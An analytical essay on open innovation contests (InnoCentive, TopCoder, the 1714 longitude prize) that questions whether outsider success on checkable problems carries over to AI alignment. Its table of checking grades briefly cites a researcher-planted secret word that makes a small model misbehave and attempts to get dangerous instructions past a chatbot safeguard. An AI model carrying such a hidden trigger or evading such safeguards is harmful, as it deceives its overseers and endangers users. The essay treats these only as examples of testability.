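# Does outsider success on checkable posted problems carry over to AI alignment?

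## What are open problem contests, and what could they say about AI alignment?

In an open problem contest, an organisation publishes a problem it has been unable to solve, invites anyone to send in an answer, and pays a prize for an answer that works. Lakhani (2006) called this method broadcast search in his MIT doctoral thesis, *The Core and the Periphery in Distributed and Self-Organizing Innovation Systems*, and contrasted it with local search, in which a firm's own staff look for answers close to what they already know. The party that posts the problem and judges the answers is the seeker, and a person who submits an answer is a solver.

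Some winners are outsiders, meaning their expertise lies outside the problem's field. Lakhani describes a firm whose laboratory could not work out the toxicological significance of a pathology it had observed. The firm posted the question, and a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, the study of protein structure through crystals, answered it with methods common in her field.

Cases like hers, in which an outsider answered a question that a company's own laboratory could not, suggest that outsiders might also help with other unsolved problems, such as AI alignment. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Whether outsiders can help depends on what let them win the contests and whether alignment has the same feature.

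### One contest, from posting to payment

InnoCentive, a spin-off of the drug maker Eli Lilly, opened in June 2001. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 problems that 26 firms posted there. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, sometimes after several years of work.

To start a contest, scientists from the seeker firm and InnoCentive's staff write a two- to three-page statement that gives the problem, the criteria for judging success, the deadline, the prize and a scientific category. Prizes in this set ranged from $2,000 to $105,000, with a median of $25,000, and deadlines ranged from two weeks to about eighteen months. For 58% of the problems, the seeker wanted a "reduction to practice", meaning the actual chemical or biological agent or detailed experimental results. For the rest, it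 wanted a theoretical answer on paper.

InnoCentive then announces the problem to everyone on its list, which grew to more than 80,000 people during the study. To join, people give their name, email address and scientific interests, and nobody checks their credentials. Interested people read an abstract, then must accept terms on confidentiality and intellectual property to see the full statement. Most stop at the abstract, and the rest work without knowing who else is trying or how many answers have come in.

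InnoCentive's staff screen the answers and forward those that meet the requirements. The seeker's scientists judge them without knowing who sent them, so a solver's reputation and degree don't count. If an answer meets the criteria, the seeker pays and the solver transfers the rights to the idea. For example, John Davis, a chemical researcher at Illinois State University, won $20,000 in 2007 for his answer to a problem from the Oil Spill Recovery Institute, according to the trade publisher Hart Energy. If no answer meets the criteria, the seeker keeps its money and gives up any right to use what the solvers sent. InnoCentive can audit the seeker's laboratories to enforce this.

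Seekers can withhold the prize because they have said beforehand what would earn it. Under the platform's current rules, described in Wazoku's *Types of Challenges*, a seeker who posts a theoretical problem owes an award only if an answer meets all the criteria. But in a brainstorming contest, where the seeker wants ideas and has no fixed target, Wazoku guarantees that at least one solver will win.

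### The longitude prize of 1714

Writers on contests often cite the British longitude prize as a forerunner. To find a ship's longitude, its east–west position, a navigator needs to know the exact time at a distant reference point, and in the early eighteenth century nobody could keep that time at sea. In the 1714 Act, Parliament noted that mathematicians already had methods "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice" (transcribed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Explorers*), and it offered a public reward for a better one.

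Parliament set a numerical success criterion, the condition an answer must meet to count as a solution. According to *The Longitude Reward*, a method accurate to one degree would earn £10,000, two-thirds of a degree £15,000, and half a degree, or 30 nautical miles, £20,000. An inventor would receive half the money once a majority of the commissioners agreed that the method worked up to eighty nautical miles from shore, and the other half after a voyage to the West Indies. The top prize equalled more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025), a review of a new history of the prize. *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Parliament chose the commissioners as people fit to judge ideas and never meant them to be a standing committee. They did not meet as a group until 1737.

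Isaac Newton, who advised them in the early years, insisted that only astronomy could supply the answer. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, built timekeepers instead. The earth turns one degree every four minutes, so half a degree is two minutes of clock time. On a six-week passage, a clock could drift by just under three seconds a day and stay within half a degree. Harrison aimed for three seconds a day. On a voyage to Jamaica that ended in January 1762, his fourth timekeeper was five seconds out. The Naval Historical Society of Australia puts that error at less than one nautical mile, when the Act allowed thirty.

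Harrison was an outsider to astronomy, where Newton had placed the problem, but he was a skilled clockmaker. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* reports that his longcase clocks of the 1720s were accurate to one second a month, far better than any others of the time. He also had support. Oxford University Press' *The historian and the longitude* (2017) recounts that Fellows of the Royal Society backed him from the 1730s and that the commissioners had granted him £4,000 by 1760.

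The criterion still caused trouble. The commissioners ruled that the Jamaica trial was not sufficient and ordered another, to Barbados, and in 1764 the watch again kept time within the strictest limit. By then nobody disputed the measurement. But Parliament had asked for a method "Practicable and Useful at Sea", and the single voyage it named as the test could not show whether Harrison had been lucky, or whether an ordinary maker could copy the watch at a reasonable cost. The commissioners recommended paying half the reward once Harrison explained the mechanism, and the rest once other makers had produced similar timekeepers. The Harrisons replied that John Harrison had already met the terms of 1714 and that the commissioners were changing the rules. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes the quarrel as one about adequate testing, disclosure and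 replicability. The last of Harrison's money came from Parliament, not the Board. Both sides had a case. Harrison's watch never went into regular production, and the chronometer that sailors eventually used, made manageable by John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw, was quite different from his.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) supplied the vocabulary that researchers on contests still use. Simon worked on early AI programs and wanted to know whether some problems were beyond them in principle. He called a problem well structured to the extent that it has six features. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The other five concern how the solver reaches the answer. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and the states in between; the moves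 from one state to another; and any knowledge gained along the way. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation matches the laws of nature exactly. All of this takes only a practical amount of computation and search.

A problem that lacks these features is ill structured. Simon's example is an architect designing a house with no standard plan to copy. At the start, the architect has no definite criterion for a good design and no way to list the possible materials and forms. Even with a careful model, the architect can't tell that the roof will leak.

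Simon wrote that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He found even chess hard to classify. A best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so a chess program maximises an approximate score instead, and the move with the best score can still lose the game. Simon went further and claimed that problems in the world are hardly ever well structured to begin with, and that people give them structure when they prepare them for a solver.

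In a contest, that preparation is the seeker's job. Lakhani says that "a cure for cancer" would be a poor problem to post, while a method for isolating a specific gene might be a reasonable one. He also describes a firm that was stuck in its search for its next product. While drafting the problem statement with InnoCentive's staff, its scientists realised that they needed molecules able to break the cross-links between proteins. They posted that problem and received an answer. The solver deserves credit for the molecules, but a good part of the discovery happened before the problem was posted.

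Simon's discussion of theorem proving also helps show what an outsider adds. A mechanical proof checker gives the theorem a definite test, but a mathematician may find the proof only by borrowing an analogy or a technique from somewhere else. The search then stops being well structured, because nobody had listed the borrowed idea among the available resources. Similarly, in the contests that Jeppesen and Lakhani studied, the seeker fixes the test but leaves the method open, and outsiders are useful for finding a method.

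### Why parts of alignment have no test

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK's AI Security Institute gives alignment researchers three aims: AI should do what people mean it to do, cause no harmful side effects along the way, and stay under human control. The institute also warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable and autonomous ones.

As that warning implies, some alignment questions have no test today because they are about systems that nobody has built, and a researcher cannot try out a safety method on a model that does not yet exist. Even if the model did exist, it might write a plan or a program too intricate for its overseers to follow. They could see that the output looks right, but it might still not do what they intended, and this is most likely where the system knows more than they do. This is Simon's chess problem with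 higher stakes, since people must score an approximation and hope that it tracks what they want. People's intentions are also vague and in conflict with one another, so in some cases there is no clear criterion to test against.

This applies to only part of the field. Alignment researchers also prove theorems and run experiments on existing models, and many of those results are as checkable as solutions to InnoCentive problems.

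### Four grades of checking

Because problems differ so much in how far anyone can check an answer, it helps to sort them by the strongest check available now.

| Grade | What the check can establish | Everyday example | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive test | Whether an answer works | Does this key open the door? | Which secret word, planted by researchers in a small model, makes it misbehave? |
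| Refutation-only check | That an answer fails, but never that it succeeds | Is this padlock impossible to pick? | Does this safeguard block every attempt to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot? |
| Expert judgment | What specialists think of an answer, where no decisive test exists | Which architect has designed the better house? | Which alignment proposals deserve funding? |
| No present check | Nothing yet | Will a newborn like her name when she is forty? | Will a training method keep working on systems more capable than their overseers? |

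A decisive test can be a proof, a measured score or a laboratory trial. The researchers planted the secret word themselves, so they know at once whether a solver has found it.

The claim that the padlock or the chatbot safeguard is secure covers every possible attack. One success by a locksmith, or one cleverly worded request that gets through, disproves it, while a thousand failed attempts don't prove it because the next one may work. Outsiders can do valuable work by breaking other people's answers, but showing that a new answer is sound is much harder for them.

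The UK AISI programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 won funding. The reviewers judged whether a line of research seemed worth pursuing, not whether it would make a powerful system safe.

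Specialists also have opinions on questions that nobody can yet check, but these opinions differ from expert judgment because no feedback has tested them. Architects have watched people live in houses, so those who judge houses poorly eventually find out. Nobody has watched how a system far more capable than its overseers behaves after a given kind of training, so experience has not yet corrected anyone's opinion about that.

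A grade applies to a question at a particular date, and one problem can contain questions of different grades. The accuracy of Harrison's watch in degrees had a decisive test, but whether the watch was "practicable and useful" depended on the commissioners' judgment until other makers could try to copy it. On InnoCentive, a seeker can test an enzyme stabiliser in a flask, but its scientists must rely more on expert judgment to assess a theoretical answer, at least until someone runs the experiment. A large problem that can't yet be checked may still contain subproblems that have a decisive test.

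### The inference from contests to alignment

The argument that contests give outsiders standing on alignment runs as follows.

1. Outsiders often solve research problems that seekers post openly.
2. Alignment has unsolved research problems.
3. So outsiders can be expected to contribute to alignment.

Jeppesen and Lakhani support the first step. They found that solvers further from a problem's field were more likely to win, although those who posted the 166 problems declared only 49 of them solved. The second step is uncontroversial, and organisations have already posted some alignment problems for prizes. But the conclusion follows only if alignment problems are like the posted problems in whatever made outsiders succeed. This is a claim of transfer, meaning that a result found for one kind of problem also holds for another.

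Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that solvers from other fields bring different ways of representing a problem and different rules for searching, and are free of assumptions that may have misled the specialists. This explanation isn't specific to chemistry, so it gives one reason to think outsider success could carry over to alignment. UK AISI makes a similar bet by funding mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. However, its reviewers assess the team and it pays before the work is done, whereas a contest seeker pays an anonymous solver afterwards for a finished answer.

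The same authors also give a reason for doubt. They call a clear statement of the problem and a criterion for its solution the "sine qua non" of solving problems through an open market. If they are right, the winners needed both of these as well as a fresh perspective, and alignment questions that nobody can yet check lack the criterion. The contest record cannot show how much that matters, because all 166 problems had a seeker who could write down what would count as success.

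## What did the main study of posted science problems find about outsiders?

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied contests that reached up to 80,000 people, but their finding about outsiders comes from a survey in which 39 winners took part. The strength of that finding depends on how the people reached were narrowed down to those 39.

### From 80,000 people to 39 winners

During the study, 14,659 people opened the full statement of at least one problem, 993 sent in an answer and 59 won a prize. An average problem drew about 240 readers and 10 entries. Outsiders solved 49 problems, or 29.5% of those posted, which is a good rate given that the firms' own laboratories had failed to solve most of them. An individual entrant's chance of ever winning was much lower, at about one in seventeen. Of the winners, 87.5% won only once, so the platform's results did not depend on a few star solvers.

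Some winners had unexpected backgrounds. One firm wanted a food-grade polymer delivery system and paid for four different solutions, which came from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist.

InnoCentive's records did not show how far each solver's expertise lay from the problem, so the researchers surveyed all 993 entrants, asking each about one particular entry. Of these, 320 completed the survey. Winners were more likely than losers to reply (64% against 30%), so they made up 12% of respondents, compared with 6% of all entrants.

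The authors also had to account for self-selection. People who enter a problem may differ from those who read the statement and leave, so comparing only entrants could mislead. Their model therefore has two stages. The entry stage covers 12,786 people who had opened a problem statement, and estimates who submits an answer from the size of the prize, whether the seeker wanted a working demonstration, whether the problem matched the person's declared interests, and a few other facts. The winning stage covers the 320 respondents, and estimates who won from their distance from the problem, gender, familiarity with similar problems, number of interests and whether these matched the problem, and hours of work, with a correction for self-selection carried over from the entry stage.

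The model's entry stage counts only 320 of the 12,786 people as having submitted an answer, although 993 did. It seems to group the other 673 entrants with the people who didn't enter, in which case it mixes the decision to enter a contest with the decision to answer a survey.

### What the 3.3% means

Each respondent rated the problem on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant "inside your field of expertise", 4 meant at its boundary and 7 meant outside it. In the accepted manuscript, Jeppesen and Lakhani write that each step up the scale raises the odds of winning by 3.3%. In the published abstract, they say only that winning was more likely the further the problem was from the respondent's field.

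Among the respondents, 39 won and 281 lost, so the odds of winning were 39 to 281, or 0.139, and the probability was 39 in 320, or 12.2%. A 3.3% rise in the odds would raise the probability only to about 12.5%, while a rise of 3.3 percentage points would raise it to 15.5%.

The 3.3% appears to be a change in probability, measured in percentage points. The authors used a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, in which one step changes the probability by the coefficient times a slope that depends on the starting probability. Putting the average respondent's answers into their equation gives a starting probability of 58% and a slope of 0.39. The coefficient on distance is 0.087, so one step adds about 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. Multiplying the coefficient's standard error, 0.045, by the same slope gives about 0.018, close to the 0.017 they report for the 3.3%.

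But the 58% is the model's estimate for people entered whether or not they would have chosen to enter, and no real group of solvers won that often. Real entrants started from a much lower chance of winning, so the same coefficient changes their chance by less. The table starts with a solver who has a 12.2% chance on a problem rated 1 and shows what each reading implies for problems further away.

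| Reading | Chance on a problem rated 2 | Chance on a problem rated 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds rise 3.3% per step | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| Probability rises 3.3 points per step | 15.5% | 32.0% |
| Coefficient of 0.087 applied from a 12.2% start | 14.1% | 26.0% |

In the bottom row, the gain from one step is about two percentage points. This estimate is the most realistic of the three, but it is only approximate because it leaves out the correction for self-selection.

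An earlier analysis of the same survey also rules out reading the later paper's 3.3% as a change in odds. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007), in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, estimated that moving from fully inside to fully outside one's field raised the probability of winning by 10%. Their coefficient implies that each step on the scale raises the odds of winning by roughly 25%, several times 3.3%. Over the whole scale, that is about the difference between a 4% and a 14% chance of winning.

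Gender provides a check on how much the 58% baseline inflates these effects. Jeppesen and Lakhani treated women as a second kind of outsider, arguing that scientific institutions had kept many of them at the margins. They estimated that being a woman raised the probability of winning by 23.4 percentage points, again from a high baseline. They inferred gender from names, so it was available for every entrant. Of the 113 women who entered, 9 won (8.0%), compared with 50 of the 880 men (5.7%). This raw gap of 2.3 points is about a tenth of the modelled one. It doesn't adjust for hours worked or anything else, but the modelled figure is a poor guide to what happened to actual entrants. The same check isn't possible for distance, which only the survey respondents rated.

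### How firm the effect is

The evidence for the distance effect is weak by the usual standard, which counts a result as statistically significant if a gap that large would appear less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. When the model includes distance but not gender, the effect is significant only at the looser 10% level. When it includes both, the coefficient is significant at 5%, but the 3.3-point effect computed from it is significant only at 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 6.6 points. The correlation between distance and winning is 0.088, so distance alone accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who won.

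About a tenth of the respondents had worked in teams, and the survey asked only one member of each team how far the problem was from their expertise. When Jeppesen and Lakhani dropped those 36 people, the coefficient fell from 0.087 to 0.080 and its p-value rose from 0.05 to 0.11. They attributed the change to the smaller sample. That is reasonable, since the estimate barely moved, but the result was not secure to begin with if removing a tenth of the sample made it lose significance.

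The result also appears in Lakhani's thesis and in the 2007 paper, where its p-value is 0.044. But all three analyses use the same survey, so their agreement shows that the finding survives some changes of method, not that it would appear again with new people. InnoCentive also had a stake in the answer. Two of the four authors in 2007 worked there, although the paper credits the design and analysis to the two academics. Lakhani joined InnoCentive's scientific advisory board after he had collected and analysed the data.

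### How far outside the winners were

Lakhani reports that winners rated their problems 3.35 on average and other entrants rated theirs 2.79, on a scale where 4 marks the boundary of the solver's own field. Most people in both groups placed the problem inside their field or at its edge. Lakhani and colleagues wrote in their 2007 paper that successful solvers worked at the boundary of their fields or outside them, which is true of some winners but not the typical one. A more accurate summary is that people near the edge of their field did somewhat better than people at its centre.

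They were also highly trained. In Jeppesen and Lakhani's sample, 65% held a PhD and another 19% had some other advanced degree. The crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem was new to toxicology but expert in a method that turned out to apply there.

According to the thesis, 72.5% of winners also built on a solution that they or someone else had already developed, and the rest started from scratch. Losing entrants reused earlier work about as often, so reuse doesn't explain who won, but it helps explain how a stranger could quickly solve a problem that had occupied a laboratory for years, since much of the work already existed in another field. Winners spent an average of 112 hours adapting or developing their answers, compared with 33 hours for losers. Spending more hours predicted winning in every version of the model, though this may be partly because people with a promising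 idea have a reason to keep working.

When they joined, solvers ticked their scientific interests on a list. Those who ticked fewer were slightly more likely to win, though the effect was significant only at the 10% level. Lakhani and colleagues also found that problems were more likely to be solved when each entrant was more specialised and when the entrants together had a wider range of interests. Once they accounted for that range, the number of entries made no significant difference. The effects of range and number are hard to separate, since a problem that attracts more people will usually attract more fields, and Lakhani concedes in his thesis that such problems may simply be easier.

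This suggests that posting a problem works because many specialists check it against what they already know, and now and then one of them has a method that fits. Being far from the problem's field helps only if the solver brings something relevant from their own. In alignment, the closest counterpart to a typical winner would be a scientist in a neighbouring discipline who already has a relevant technique. The study provides little evidence about people without technical training.

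### How checkable the problems were

In all the results above, success means that the seeker accepted the answer. Acceptance required a working demonstration for 58% of the problems and only a written proposal for the rest.

If these contests worked because they required a physical demonstration, solve rates should differ between contests with and without one. Lakhani and colleagues break the results down by field.

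| Field | Problems | Share needing only a written answer | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis | 71 | 30% | 22 (31%) |
| Formulation | 27 | 66% | 8 (30%) |
| Analytical chemistry | 16 | 50% | 1 (6%) |
| Polymers | 13 | 54% | 1 (8%) |
| Biochemistry | 11 | 27% | 0 |
| Molecular biology | 7 | 43% | 2 (29%) |
| Biology | 7 | 71% | 5 (71%) |
| All others | 14 | 57% | 10 (71%) |

Seekers accepted answers to almost the same share of synthesis problems, which mostly required a demonstration, as formulation problems, which mostly did not. The share varies widely among the smaller fields, but they have so few problems that one or two answers would change it substantially.

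The regressions are consistent with this. In Lakhani's thesis, written problems were more likely to be solved when he accounted only for field and year, but the difference was no longer significant once he added prize size. Seekers offered larger prizes for demonstrations, and a larger prize may indicate a harder problem. In the 2007 paper, demonstrations were slightly more likely to be solved, but the difference was again not significant (p = 0.171). With only 132 problems, that analysis could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

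The distance effect comes mostly from written answers. Only 30% of the survey respondents had entered a problem that required a demonstration, compared with 46% of the entrants who did not respond. So for most respondents, a specialist read a proposal and decided whether it met the stated requirements. This counts against the idea that outsiders succeed only when their answers can be tested in a laboratory. However, these specialists had usually tried to solve the problem themselves and had written the requirements, so they knew what a working answer had to do.

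There is little evidence on how the accepted answers performed afterwards. Lakhani cites a consultancy that assessed 12 solved problems from one anonymous seeker and estimated their gross value at $10.3 million, compared with $333,500 in prizes. Most of the 12 had required a demonstration, and no comparable assessment covers the written proposals as a group.

### The limits the authors set

Jeppesen and Lakhani present the contest as a way to solve problems with "clear solution criteria but significant uncertainty about the most appropriate solution approach", and they call the criteria the "sine qua non". They do not claim that outsiders are good at solving problems in general.

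They also don't know how firms chose which problems to post. A firm might have held back its most important problems, or posted those it expected strangers to solve. So they write that "we need to be cautious about our ability to extrapolate our findings" to every type of problem a firm may face. But they point out that firms were paying substantial sums for answers to real problems that their own staff had failed to solve.

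The judges may also have favored unfamiliar answers. After several failed attempts, a seeker's scientists might find an approach from another field attractive because it looks different. Blind judging protects only against bias about the person, because the approach itself can still reveal that it came from elsewhere. Jeppesen and Lakhani reply that a firm would be unlikely to buy an answer too outlandish for it to use. This is more convincing for demonstrations than for written proposals, which gave the judges less evidence.

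Their most important caveat is that solvers decided for themselves whether their knowledge was relevant, and those who felt too far from a problem probably didn't enter. The authors suspect that distance helps up to a point and then hurts, and that their sample covers only the range where it helps. *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, a conference paper on the same kind of contest, also warns that distance can discourage solvers from taking part. If distance does hurt past some point, the finding applies to outsiders who have reason to think they can help, and it would be a mistake to recruit people for their distance alone.

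### Later tests of the distance effect

The closest retest is Acar and van den Ende's *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* (2016), which surveyed people who had entered InnoCentive contests between December 2009 and May 2012, using the same 1-to-7 scale. Of the 3,005 people contacted, 646 gave usable replies, and 230 of those had entered a contest that already had a winner. The contests again included both demonstrations and written proposals.

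This time distance made no difference on average, with an odds ratio of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29), where 1 means no effect. Hours of work again strongly predicted winning. If the ratio is per step on the scale, as seems likely, the interval includes the 25% rise in odds implied by the 2007 paper, so this result does not refute the earlier one. The interval is equally compatible with distance lowering the odds of winning.

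Acar and van den Ende had predicted that the effect of distance would depend on how people worked, and their data supported this. Distant solvers did better when they put in many hours and drew on a narrow range of knowledge, while solvers close to the problem did better with many hours and a wide range. Among people who put in little time, distance hardly mattered. Their explanation is that insiders need to search widely to escape the first idea their training suggests, whereas outsiders already have an unfamiliar idea and need to concentrate on making it fit the problem. The crystallographer matches their description of outsiders, since she applied a method common in her own field to one question in toxicology.

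The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a three-way interaction among 218 people, few of whom can have won. Small samples often produce such patterns by chance. The authors also note that their data are correlational and rely on solvers' self-reports.

Two studies in other settings point in different directions. *Whose and which problems get solved?* examined 1,039 requests for help inside one company and found that the more complex problems were more likely to be solved, as were those described simply enough for a broad audience. That fits the idea that useful answers come from unexpected people. *The Impact of Sources of Inspiration on the Genesis of Innovative Ideas* (Chan, 2014), which used an expert panel to judge the results, challenged the belief that distant sources give designers their best ideas. Neither study directly tests whether a solver from another field is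 more likely to win a contest, and the two InnoCentive surveys are consistent with a modest advantage for such solvers or none.

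## How does a clear test of success help an open contest?

Every problem that Jeppesen and Lakhani studied came with a success criterion, so we have to infer the criterion's own effect from theory and some arithmetic. With a criterion, solvers in distant fields can see what the seeker wants and better judge whether they have a chance, and the seeker can find a good entry among many poor ones.

### Telling strangers what the seeker wants

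A firm's own chemists know from daily work what makes a result usable, such as how pure a compound must be and what the factory can handle, but an outsider has only the problem statement. Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), in *Using the Crowd as an Innovation Partner*, advise firms to restate the problem in general terms that many outsiders can understand immediately, and to remove details that would reveal company secrets, which may mean splitting the problem into several smaller contests. They also say the firm must choose a scoring system at the start and commit to it.

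A vague problem statement probably hurts outsiders more than specialists, because specialists fill the gaps with assumptions they share with whoever posted the problem, while outsiders fill them with their own.

A contest problem can define the goal precisely without specifying a method. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. One of its problems is to find the most popular person in a social network of differing ethnicities in the least computing time. A good program needs both graph theory and methods for parsing text, but competitors have to work that out. TopCoder can leave the method open because software scores the result.

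In *Reflections on the 2022 AMR Decade Award*, Afuah and Tucci (2023) revisited their 2012 article on why posting a problem to a crowd can work better than a firm searching for the answer itself. The answer may be far from what the firm's staff know but close to what someone in the crowd knows, so posting the problem turns a distant search into a local one. This works only if that person recognises the problem as one they can solve, and they have little besides the problem statement to judge by.

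### Helping solvers judge their own chances

Most people who read an InnoCentive problem never sent in an answer, and the same happened with one TopCoder problem. In July 2006, TopCoder asked competitors to write a program that calculated a probability in a three-on-three basketball game. Of the 338 people who opened the problem, 66 submitted a program, and 47 of those programs passed the tests. Some of the people who didn't submit may have run out of time, but those who could see that their program didn't work had no reason to submit it.

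Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, built a mathematical model of contests based on what solvers can know before they submit. In a trial-and-error project, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, solvers can't predict which attempt will work, but they can see how each performs and submit the best. In an ideation project, such as designing a new kind of binder, solvers learn how good their entry is only when the seeker reacts to it. In an expertise-based project, such as adapting a known process to a new factory, skill and effort alone determine the result.

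For ideation projects, they derive how much effort each solver will put in:

effort = θ²(n − 1) / (μcn²)

Here θ is how strongly effort improves an entry, n is the number of entrants, c is the cost of effort, and μ is how much the seeker's reactions vary for reasons that solvers can't foresee. Doubling μ halves the effort, because working harder does little for a solver who can't predict the verdict. Adding entrants also reduces each solver's effort. With 200 entrants, each puts in about one-eighteenth as much effort as with 10. The exact figures depend on the model's simplifications, such as the assumption that solvers have equal ability.

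Solvers must also trust the seeker to stick to the criterion. After Harrison's dispute with the commissioners, a clockmaker with a good design might reasonably have wondered whether meeting the published terms would be enough.

### Finding ten sound answers among a thousand

Suppose a contest draws 1,000 entries, of which 10 are sound. The seeker's check passes 90% of the sound entries and 10% of the unsound ones. Of the 108 entries that pass, 9 are sound, or about 8%. If the check passed only 0.1% of the unsound entries, about one would get through, and roughly 90% of the entries that passed would be sound.

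Catching every sound entry would help much less. If the weaker check passed all 10, the share of passed entries that are sound would rise only from 8% to 9%. The odds that a passed entry is sound equal the odds before the check, here 10 to 990, multiplied by the pass rate for sound entries divided by the pass rate for unsound ones. This ratio is 9 for the weaker check and 900 for the stricter one. It must exceed 99 for a passed entry to be more likely sound than not, so a check that passes 90% of sound entries must pass fewer than 1 in 110 unsound ones.

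A proof checker or a laboratory trial can reject nearly all unsound entries. A specialist reading a written proposal may let more through, and this becomes a bigger problem as the contest grows. Suppose a contest has 1,000 entries, 10 of them sound, and wider publicity brings in another 9,000, also with 10 sound. A check that passes 90% of sound entries and 10% of unsound ones now passes 18 sound entries and 998 unsound ones. The seeker has twice as many good answers as before, but they make up less than 2% of the entries that pass. With a stricter check that passes only 0.1% of unsound entries, they make up 64%.

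If solvers can run the test themselves, they can catch many unsound entries before submitting them. In the original contest, if nine in ten people with an unsound answer noticed and dropped out, the weaker check would pass 9 sound entries and about 10 unsound ones. Without this self-screening, a second check of the entries that passed would do nearly as well, even if it were no stricter than the first, provided that its mistakes were independent of the first's. It would raise the share of sound entries from 8% to 45%, and a third such check would raise it to 88%. But if every reviewer misses the same errors, the extra checks remove no unsound entries.

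TopCoder's competitors provide an extra check on each other's programs. TopCoder's software runs each program on hundreds of test cases, which can show that a program fails but can't prove that it always works. Competitors may therefore examine a rival's code and submit a case they think will break it. If they are right, they gain 50 points and the rival loses all the points for that problem, and if they are wrong, they lose 25. TopCoder adds each successful case to the tests that everyone's program must pass.

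A seeker without software to check entries may also judge them less well as their number grows. According to ESMT Berlin's *Companies failing to tap full potential of crowdsourcing*, a study of 922 organisations and 105,127 suggestions from outside contributors found that a large pool of suggestions led organisations to concentrate on familiar ones and filter out unfamiliar ones. If contest judges do the same, a sound answer from an outsider is less likely to pass than an equally sound one from a specialist.

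### Picking the best of many entries

Some seekers have no pass mark and want the best entry they can get. Terwiesch and Xu point out that a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones. The quality of the entry such a seeker picks depends on how many entries it receives and how well it judges them.

Quality here is measured in standard deviations above the average entry. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 200 entries will on average be 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and a perfect judge will pick it. An imperfect judge's scores have some correlation r with true quality, where 0 means that the scores carry no information and 1 means that they are perfect. The expected quality of the entry with the highest score is then

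r × (expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution)

With 200 entries and r = 0.3, this is about 0.82. A perfect judge would do slightly better with only 3 entries, where the expected maximum is 0.85. The imperfect judge does so badly because an entry that scores one standard deviation above average is expected to be only 0.3 standard deviations better than average. The rest is luck, and the winner of a large contest has usually had a lot of it.

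| Entries | r = 1 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.92 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

At r = 0.3, increasing the entries from 200 to 1,000 raises the expected quality of the winner by 0.15. The seeker could gain as much by keeping 200 entries and improving its judge enough to raise r to about 0.35.

The formula assumes that entries are independent, that quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed and unrelated, and that the seeker always takes the top score. It can fail badly if the errors have heavier tails than quality, meaning that enormous errors are more common than enormously good entries. As the contest grows, the highest scores then increasingly go to entries the judge has badly overrated, and the winner's expected quality can fall back towards that of an average entry.

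For example, suppose one entry in 100, whatever its quality, contains a subtle mistake that makes it look flawless to the judge, who scores every other entry correctly. The judge gives these deceptive entries full marks and picks among them at random. With 20 entries, the winner's expected quality is 1.53. With 200, at least one deceptive entry will probably be present, and the expected quality drops to 0.37. With 1,000, it is practically zero. This seeker does best with about 20 entries, so publicity that attracted many more would lower the winner's expected quality.

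If quality has a heavier tail than the judge's errors, a brilliant answer may be so much better than the rest that even a poor judge notices it, and a larger contest keeps helping.

### Which problems suit an open call

Management scholars have mostly approached this question by asking how a problem's parts fit together. Jackson Nickerson and Todd Zenger argued in 2004 that the key feature is decomposability, meaning that people can improve one part without upsetting the others. Independent specialists can then work on separate parts, each guided by their own results, and a firm can buy the answers on the market. When the parts interact, people have to pool what they know, because a change that improves one part may spoil another. Nickerson and Zenger concluded that a firm should solve such problems internally, because independent parties have reason to keep valuable knowledge to themselves.

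Felin and Zenger (2014), in *Closed or open innovation*, extended this approach to six ways of organising the work. Four are open (markets, partnerships, contests and communities of contributors) and two are internal to the firm. The six differ in how people share knowledge and are rewarded, and in who owns the result. In a contest, competitors usually work separately and only the winners are paid, so it best suits a problem that one person or team can solve alone. Terwiesch and Xu similarly exclude highly complex problems with ill-defined interfaces, because coordinating the solvers would cost too much.

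Afuah and Tucci argue in their 2012 article that whether a firm should post a problem depends on the problem, the knowledge needed to solve it, the crowd, and the solutions, which someone will have to evaluate.

Economists had also advised seekers to limit the number of entrants, in some models to just two, because each entrant puts in less effort when there are more rivals. Terwiesch and Xu found that a seeker who wants only the single best entry should let everyone into an ideation or trial-and-error contest. Each doubling of the number of entrants adds the same amount to the value of the best entry, and in their model this gain outweighs the lost effort.

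They also conclude, surprisingly, that a contest helps with trial-and-error projects, which have the clearest tests, only if outsiders can run the experiments more cheaply, because the firm could run the same ones itself. This follows from their assumption that every solver's experiments are equally promising. Jeppesen and Lakhani reject that assumption and attribute outsider success to people from different fields trying different things. That variety comes from the solvers, and a clear test lets the firm benefit from it.

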